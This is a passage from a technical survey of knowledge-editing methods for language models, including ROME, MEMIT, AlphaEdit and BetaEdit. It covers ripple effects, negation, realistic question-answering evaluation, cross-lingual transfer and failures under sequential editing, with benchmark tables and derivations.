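| MEMIT | 35.9% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| RoSE | 87.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Both parts of the remedy contributed to the gain. Specificity barely fell without C, which the researchers say is because keys for different subjects are nearly orthogonal (a typical cosine was 0.04). But even when the average cosine is low, an edit to one subject can still affect another with a similar name, and Hu and colleagues found that some pairs of subjects had almost identical keys. RoSE also needs all the new facts about a subject at once, so it can't add another fact later.

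### Consequences that do not follow

An edit can be too narrow as well as too broad. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that a new fact implies its ripple effects. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France, and so is a restaurant at its top. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests six things:

- logical generalisation, such as whether Ben becomes Anna's brother when Anna becomes Ben's sister
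- combining the new fact with what the model knows about the new answer
- combining it with a fact about another subject
- recognising the subject under another name
- keeping other correct answers when a question has several
- leaving the subject's unrelated properties alone

Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results. The benchmark covers only some of a fact's consequences, all within two steps of it, and tests one edit at a time.

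The linear-memory picture explains why some of these consequences fail. Suppose an edit makes Anna the sister of Ben. The update changes the value that the matrix returns for "Anna", but the question "Who is Ben's sister?" retrieves the value for "Ben". Unless the two names have similar keys, the edit barely changes that second value. Because so little of the edit leaks to other keys, it is specific, but it also doesn't spread to related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the hardest of the categories.

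An edit can also make unwanted changes to facts that have no logical connection to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. This fits the formula for the leak, which depends on how similar two keys are, not on whether one fact implies another.

RippleEdits scores are hard to compare across methods because they include only edits that pass an initial check that the target fact changed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the condition. A method that often fails this check may therefore be scored on a small and perhaps easier set of facts.

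### Negation and fact-checking

Benchmarks usually test whether an edited model gives the new answer where it should, and seldom test whether it also gives that answer where it shouldn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used negation to test for the second problem. They edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", then asked them to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They repeated the experiment with negated edits, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". A model that had learned the meaning of the edit would say "English" only when the edit and the prompt were both positive or both negated.

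The researchers tested MEMIT and eight related methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four datasets. They inserted 2,000 facts per dataset, 100 at a time, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the edit's target exactly.

In a second test, on fact-checking, they asked each edited model whether the new statement was true or false. The target word appears in the question, and the right answer is "true". The table shows how often Llama produced the target word after editing with MEMIT, and the last column gives its accuracy on the fact-checking test.

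| Dataset | Positive edit: "is" / "is not" | Negated edit: "is not" / "is" | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% / 69.4% | 97.8% / 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% / 87.0% | 94.8% / 83.5% | 64.4% |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5% / 6.2% | 73.7% / 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% / 60.0% | 95.6% / 79.0% | 32.8% |

In each pair, the first figure should be high and the second low. On three of the four datasets, the model usually gave the target word even when the negation made it wrong. The researchers describe a collapse on all four, but the results on WikiCounterFact are more mixed. After positive edits, the model edited with MEMIT gave the target word for only 6.2% of negated prompts, and the other methods had similarly low rates in Llama.

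We should expect this kind of error from the way ROME and MEMIT choose keys and values. The words "is" and "is not" come after the subject's name, so they can't affect the key. The value is chosen only to make "English" likely to come next, and it may well do so in both sentences. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. In both cases, the method searches for the easiest way to produce an output, and nothing in the objective specifies when that output would be wrong.

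But the negation test doesn't show how much of the error comes from the edit, because an unedited model might also handle negation badly and name the usual answer after "is not". Differences between the columns are more informative. On CounterFact, adding "not" to the prompt lowered the rate of the target word by about 29 points, so the model didn't ignore the negation entirely.

Fact-checking accuracy was lower than efficacy in 67 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and method. With MEMIT in Qwen, efficacy on CounterFact was 93.4%, but the model labeled the new statement true only 37.3% of the time. The accuracy figures are somewhat too low, because the researchers left out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit but kept those that it labeled true before and false after. The gap is still too large and consistent to dismiss, and it suggests that an edit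 can make a model produce a new answer without making it treat the statement as true.

### Ordinary question answering

Measured success rates can vary widely depending on how researchers score the response, even when the question asks directly for the new answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. They took the 12,715 questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat had answered incorrectly, inserted each correct answer with a separate edit, and asked the question again. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

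That average includes methods that work very differently from ROME. A slightly corrected version of ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT reached 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, reached 1.2%. Accuracy on older benchmarks also fell under the new scoring, so the choice of questions wasn't the main cause of the low figures.

The usual tests make four simplifications. They keep the question in exactly the form used for the edit. They use teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct next token at each step, whatever the model produced. They cut the response off at the length of the correct answer, and they give partial credit for matching some of the correct answer's tokens.

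The table shows the effect of removing each simplification in turn, measured on 3,000 questions in Llama 3 8B. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
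| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop, lowering ROME's score by almost 23 points. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. When the researchers asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. The inserted value may cause this repetition by raising the probability of the new answer for as long as the subject remains in the text, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

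Rewording the question lowered accuracy further in some models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROME's accuracy under the realistic scoring was 58.5% on the original questions and 41.1% on paraphrases written by GPT-4. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 69.1% and 57.0%.

### The same fact in another language

Translating a question changes its words, and often the spelling of the subject's name, but not the fact being asked for. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English, then tested the edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

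A leak is desirable here, because an edit made in English should also reach the key for the same subject in the other language. Let α be the leak from the English key to the foreign one. At layer 20 of Llama, α averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. Verma and colleagues relate these differences to each language's distance from English. Spelling could also explain much of the pattern, since names are usually spelled the same in German as in English, while the other three languages use different scripts. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work which found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script.

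A larger α wouldn't necessarily be enough. Let r₁ be the change that ROME makes for the English key, and r₂ the change that it would make if the researchers edited the fact directly in the other language. One can split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥

The English edit supplies αr₁, so the remaining gap is

‖r₂ − αr₁‖²/‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖²/‖r₁‖²

No choice of α removes the second term. For German, the averages were γ = 0.47, α = 0.21 and ‖r⊥‖/‖r₁‖ = 0.91, so the first term was about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. When the researchers chose the best layer for each of 82 facts, ‖r⊥‖/‖r₁‖ was still 0.77–0.80. They also could not predict the missing part from the English edit, because r₁ explained less than 4% of the variance in r₂.

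They then trained layers 16 to 25 further to try to give each fact similar internal representations across languages. The table shows the results for Llama on CounterFact. AlphaEdit, a null-space method, provides a comparison, because ROME at this layer succeeded in only 50.8% of cases even in English.

| Language | AlphaEdit, without alignment | ROME: before / after alignment | α: before / after | Right-angle part: before / after |
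|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 50.8% / – | – | – |
| German | 89.6% | 72.6% / 61.2% | 0.21 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 49.6% / 50.2% | 0.03 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 46.7% / 59.2% | 0.02 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 33.6% / 39.5% | 0.09 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.96 |

Alignment raised α considerably, but ROME improved clearly only in Urdu and Chinese and got worse in German. One possible reason is that α overshot γ, since its average went from below γ to above it in every language. In German, α was 0.86 after alignment and γ was 0.49. Alignment also lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence implies another.

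The size of the gap is also a weak predictor of whether an edit transfers. Its rank correlation with the loss from editing in English instead of the target language was only 0.11–0.22. This may be because many changes can produce the same answer, and r₂ is just the one gradient descent found. An English edit could therefore succeed in German without resembling the German edit.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

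Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model there and checking whether the answer changes. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, the method that led to ROME, didn't predict which layer was best to edit. At layer 6 of GPT-J, which ROME edits by default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13).

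"Does Localization Inform Editing?" looks for a task in which causal tracing and editing agree. The tasks are inserting a fact, erasing one, strengthening one, making the model give the answer it would give if its input were noisy, and making it give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. The last task closely imitates causal tracing. The paper tests each task with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning.

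Tracing predicted edit success best when the task was to fine-tune the model to answer correctly despite the noise. Even then, it explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. Always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

With ROME, tracing may have explained little partly because the edits worked almost perfectly in nearly every layer, so success varied too little between facts. But across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success, and tracing explained almost none of the remaining 41.5%.

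Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation that connects fact editing with patching. Let x be the vector that enters an MLP's second weight matrix W. A patch along v that sets the component v·x to c changes the MLP's output by

(c − v·x)Wv

A rank-one edit W + abᵀ changes it by

(b·x)a

In both cases, the intervention adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and the size of the multiple depends linearly on x. If c is zero and v may have any length, the patch becomes exactly a rank-one edit, because

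W(x − (v·x)v) = (W − (Wv)vᵀ)x

To go the other way and imitate a given ROME edit, one needs a v for which Wv points along a and v·x is close to a negative multiple of b·x. Makelov and colleagues showed that the best choice has the form

v = αW⁺a + u

Here α is a number to optimise, unrelated to the leak. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, so W⁺a is the shortest vector that W maps to a, and u lies in the null space of W. Since u has no effect on the output, one can choose it freely to make v·x follow b·x. In this way, u plays the same role as the disconnected direction in a dormant pathway. In GPT-2 XL, such patches closely approximated ROME's edits across a wide range of middle layers.

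One can also derive an edit from a patch. Suppose a patch changes the MLP's output at one token, where the input is x, by the vector d. The rank-one edit with a = d and b = x/‖x‖² has the same effect at that token, since b·x = 1. Makelov and colleagues report that the edits they derived from patches also had a comparable effect on the whole model.

They had already found patches that changed GPT-2 XL's answers about facts in layers where replacing the MLP's entire activation had almost no effect. For each of these patches, there is a rank-one edit to the same layer that also changes the answer, whether or not the layer normally helps to recall the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully in layers where tracing found little evidence of them. It doesn't show that every successful edit works this way, because a layer that does store the fact will usually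 allow a rank-one edit too.

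## Many edits, and protection by an approximate null space

Keeping a model up to date by editing would take thousands of edits, each applied to the weights left by the earlier ones. Researchers call this sequential editing. A rank-one edit gives all other keys a small fraction of the change meant for the edited key. These unintended changes seldom matter after one edit, but they accumulate over many.

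Suppose each edit changes one entry of a layer's output for some unrelated key by ε. If the signs of these changes are random, they partly cancel, and the total after n edits is typically √n × ε. If the signs agree, the total is n × ε. After 2,000 edits, that is about 45ε with random signs and 2,000ε with matching signs. In GPT-2 XL, an edit typically changes the output for ordinary text by roughly 1/80 of the intended change. If all edits were equally large, 2,000 of them would move the output for an unrelated key by about 56% of a full edit with random signs, and by 25 times a full edit with matching signs.

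### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to insert up to 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time, each about a different subject. At first, nearly every edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and it got worse at tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits in, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier edits and fail at every task. After that, new edits no longer worked reliably.

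Accumulated leaks can explain the slow decline but not the sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues traced the collapse to what they called disabling edits, which also broke a fresh model when applied first. These edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. MEMIT lasted longer, about 1,400 edits, and none of its collapses came from a single edit that was harmful by itself.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the disabling edits to a mistake in ROME's code. The method should use one key throughout, averaged over random prefixes. The code used this averaged key k∗ in some places and the key without a prefix, k₀, in others:

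W' = W + (v∗ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The edit still returns exactly v∗ for k₀, so it passes an efficacy test. But the denominator can be close to zero when the two keys differ. If C is the identity matrix, k∗ = (1, 1) and k₀ = (1, −0.9), the denominator is 0.1, and the key (1, 1) receives 20 times the intended change.

The table shows the results of 5,000 edits to GPT-J, with each edit made either on a fresh copy of the model or on top of the previous edits.

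| Code and setting | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, separate edits | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Corrected, separate edits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original, in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected, in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a broken model would get about 50%. The correction prevented the collapse, so a programming error caused ROME's most dramatic failure, not the treatment of the layer as a linear memory. The correction didn't prevent the gradual damage, and the neighbourhood score was still 21 points lower with sequential edits than with separate ones.

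### Whether keys must be orthogonal

Hu and colleagues extended ROME's formula to a sequence of edits. After n edits, the output for an unrelated key k has changed by

p(k₁, k)δ₁ + p(k₂, k)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k)δₙ

where δᵢ is the change that edit i makes for its own key kᵢ, and p(kᵢ, k) is the leak from kᵢ to k. They call this sum the interference term. The same sum describes damage to earlier edits, except that only later edits contribute, so the oldest edits suffer most. The leak is zero when two keys are orthogonal after whitening. Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing requires such orthogonality, and that overlap between keys is "the fundamental reason" why long sequences of edits fail.

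The formula is correct for ROME's update, but other updates can avoid the leak even when the keys are not orthogonal. Suppose the key to edit is (1, 1) and the key to preserve is (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. With C equal to the identity matrix, ROME leaks 50% of the change to the second key. An update with the row vector b = (0, 1) makes the full change for the first key and none for the second, because b·(1, 1) = 1 and b·(1, 0) = 0.

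The actual requirement is weaker: the edited key must not be a weighted sum of the keys to preserve. If k∗ = 2k₁ − k₂ and the outputs for k₁ and k₂ stay the same, then

W'k∗ = 2W'k₁ − W'k₂ = 2Wk₁ − Wk₂ = Wk∗

and the edit has no effect. Once the preserved keys span the whole space, every possible key is such a sum, and no lossless edit exists.

Orthogonal keys wouldn't guarantee harmless edits either, because they don't prevent "loud facts", where mentioning the edited subject affects the text that follows.

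Hu and colleagues found some large leaks in every model, and many of those in the first layer seemed to come from shared name endings. Their full list for GPT-J supports that explanation. Seven pairs of facts had a leak of 100%. One pair had the same subject, the University of Washington, and the names in the other six ended in the same letters, as in "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud". The next largest leak was 13%, between "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000". The 100% leaks occur because GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives information about the current token only. Any two names with the same last token therefore have the same key. Editors usually change later layers, where this explanation doesn't apply.

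Hu and colleagues also say that interference grows linearly with the number of edits, which would require the contributions to point consistently in one direction. The leaks they measured were centred on zero, which fits growth closer to the square root of that number, unless the leaks and the intended changes are correlated. To show the effect on a model, they used ROME to edit GPT-J until it forgot unrelated facts. This doesn't isolate overlap as the cause of the forgetting, and if they used ROME's original code, disabling edits may have contributed.

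### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to avoid MEMIT's trade-off between inserting new facts and preserving old ones by making edits only in directions that the old keys don't use. It has four steps:

1. Collect the keys to preserve. The paper describes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, whose keys form the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys don't use. For an eigenvector u of K₀K₀ᵀ with length one, the eigenvalue equals ‖K₀ᵀu‖², the sum of the keys' squared components along u. If it is zero, every key is orthogonal to u.
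3. Put these eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ, which projects any vector onto the unused directions.
4. Look for an update of the form Δ = MP, choosing M to minimise

‖(W + MP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖MP‖² + ‖MPKₚ‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term inserts the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits. No term protects K₀, because the projection should do that already. Every column of K₀ is orthogonal to the unused directions, so PK₀ = 0 and

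ΔK₀ = MPK₀ = 0

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

The layer would then return exactly the same outputs for all the preserved keys, whatever M is and however many such updates the researcher adds. In the two-dimensional example, K₀ contains only (1, 0), so the unused direction is (0, 1) and the method finds an update along b = (0, 1).

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and its neighbourhood score was 67.9%, compared with 51.6%. In GPT-J, MEMIT already had an efficacy of 98.6%, and AlphaEdit mainly improved the neighbourhood score, from 63.6% to 75.5%. Llama 3 8B's general abilities stayed about the same through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

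But the unedited Llama 3 8B had a neighbourhood score of 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still lowered the score by almost 22 points. This drop is consistent with the algebra, which protects a fact about a neighbouring subject only if its key is a weighted sum of the keys in K₀.

### The preserved keys fill the whole space

A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries, so with 100,000 sampled keys, normally no direction is orthogonal to all of them. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector and an exact version of AlphaEdit couldn't edit anything. In practice, AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01 in a footnote, but *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports that the released code uses 0.02.

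Suppose the preserved keys in the example are (1, 0) and (1, 0.05), which together span the plane. The smaller eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is about 0.001, far below the cutoff, so the method treats its eigenvector, roughly (−0.025, 1), as unused. An edit to (1, 1) restricted to this direction then also applies about −2.6% of the change to the first preserved key and +2.6% to the second.

The interference that a cutoff of 0.02 allows depends on the scale of the keys. If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over the sampled keys, the keys have a typical component of up to √0.02, or about 0.14, along each direction that the method treats as empty. A direction with little variance can also strongly affect the output, as the bracket-matching experiments suggested. Sampling fewer keys would restore an exact null space but would leave more of the model's knowledge out of K₀.

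Liu and colleagues measured total leakage, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ holds the original outputs, during 2,000 sequential edits of Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, leakage was never zero, grew as edits accumulated, and was often larger than with MEMIT. A likely reason is that MEMIT penalises changes to the outputs for K₀ in every direction, whereas AlphaEdit dropped that penalty, so nothing limits leakage within its approximate null space.

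The guarantee can also fail after the projection. Sugawara and Okada imagined ten institutions that each make 500 private edits to GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit and then merge them. An existing merging rule multiplies each update MP by a different matrix G, and PGK₀ is usually not zero even if PK₀ is. Up to 14% of the merged update's norm lay outside the approximate null space. Compared with making all 5,000 edits in one place, the success rate fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and the neighbourhood score from 64.4% to 60.2%. A merging rule designed to match the projection restored the neighbourhood score and most of the success rate.

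### Why remembering past edits protects other abilities

AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits should obviously help the model retain those edits. Researchers had noticed that such penalties also preserve general abilities, which is less obvious. Liu and colleagues explain this by the size of the total weight change. For updates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on,

‖Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …‖² = (sum of ‖Δₜ‖²) + 2 × (sum of ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩ over all pairs)

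where ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩ is the inner product of two updates, treated as long vectors. If 2,000 updates have the same size and are orthogonal, the total is about 45 times as large as one update. If every pair has a cosine of just 0.01, it is about 205 times as large. A slight tendency to point the same way therefore outweighs the size of the individual updates.

When an editing method stores past keys and penalizes changes to their outputs, each new update avoids the directions that earlier ones used. The inner products between updates shrink, and the total change grows more slowly. Liu and colleagues proved that the total is smaller with this memory than without it, assuming no two updates have a negative inner product. The theorem is about the size of the weight change, which is only a rough guide to damage, because a large change can be harmless if no ordinary input uses its direction.

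Their experiments support the explanation. They tried to limit the total change in other ways, by doubling MEMIT's penalty on changes to ordinary text, by replacing the remembered keys with random ones, and by deleting the smallest entries of each update. All three reduced the total somewhat, but they also notably reduced efficacy.

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty on leakage to K₀ and adds the keys of past edits to the set that defines the null space. It recomputes the null space every 1,000 edits because recomputing it after each edit would be slow. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B without any memory of past edits, the method's efficacy was 0% and the model scored 10% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. With memory, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score was 59.8%.

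The next table shows efficacy after 10,000 edits, made one at a time. Here an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's most likely one. All three methods take past edits into account.

| Model | MEMIT: CounterFact / ZsRE | AlphaEdit: CounterFact / ZsRE | BetaEdit: CounterFact / ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% / 90.0% | 0% / 0% | 78.5% / 92.1% |
| GPT-J | 27.2% / 0% | 82.6% / 88.3% | 86.0% / 92.5% |
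| Llama 3 8B | 0% / 93.2% | 0% / 0% | 73.2% / 96.6% |

BetaEdit was the only method that worked in all six cases. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT in GPT-J but failed completely in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, where MEMIT still worked on ZsRE. An approximate null space therefore does not replace a penalty on leakage. Removing either of BetaEdit's two additions reduced its efficacy on CounterFact to 0% after 5,000 edits in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, but made almost no difference in GPT-J.

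The models still worked after 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, but they became less accurate on other facts. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring prompts for which the correct answer was the model's top choice fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% afterwards in Llama 3 8B, and from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3-4B.

The method also depends on edits having different keys. When the researchers read the key at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject, many edits had nearly the same key, because prompts often end in words such as "is". Efficacy in Llama 3 8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and by 2,000 edits the model had collapsed despite the memory. Liu and colleagues expect a similar problem when many edits concern the same subject.

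### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code. On the three original models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, their efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores after 2,000 edits were within about two points of the published ones.

The results on newer models varied. In Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy on CounterFact reached 99.8% and the neighbourhood score fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. Most edits also succeeded in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, but the neighbourhood scores fell by 25 and 21 points. In Gemma 2 2B, efficacy reached only 45.3%, and on ZsRE it was below 1%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra normalisation step after Gemma's MLP, which rescales the edited matrix's output. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already scored close to chance in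 their tests.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy followed by the neighbourhood score on CounterFact.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% / 87.1% | 97.5% / 66.5% | 48.2% / 46.7% | 47.5% / 44.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% / 89.5% | 99.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 49.5% | 69.4% / 52.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% / 78.1% | 99.5% / 66.1% | 49.2% / 51.3% | 48.5% / 51.8% |
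| GPT-J | 15.7% / 83.4% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 48.3% / 51.4% | 97.8% / 62.2% |

Efficacy is again a comparison of two answers, so the scores at 5,000 edits are no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around this point. But GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, which is strange for a model that had collapsed, and they don't rule out an error in the evaluation. Liu and colleagues' results make an error more likely, since AlphaEdit's efficacy in GPT-J was still 95.9% after 5,000 edits in their stricter test. For Llama 3 8B, both sets of results show that AlphaEdit fails by 5,000 edits.

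Other abilities of Llama 3 8B also declined. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, even though none of the edits concerned refusal.

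Suresh and Hariharan couldn't reproduce the quality of generated text that Fang and colleagues reported. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's consistency score, which compares generated text with a reference article, was 3.4 in the rerun, compared with the published 32.4. Part of the problem was a fault in the code that generates text in batches. Replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to their published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. It is unclear whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.
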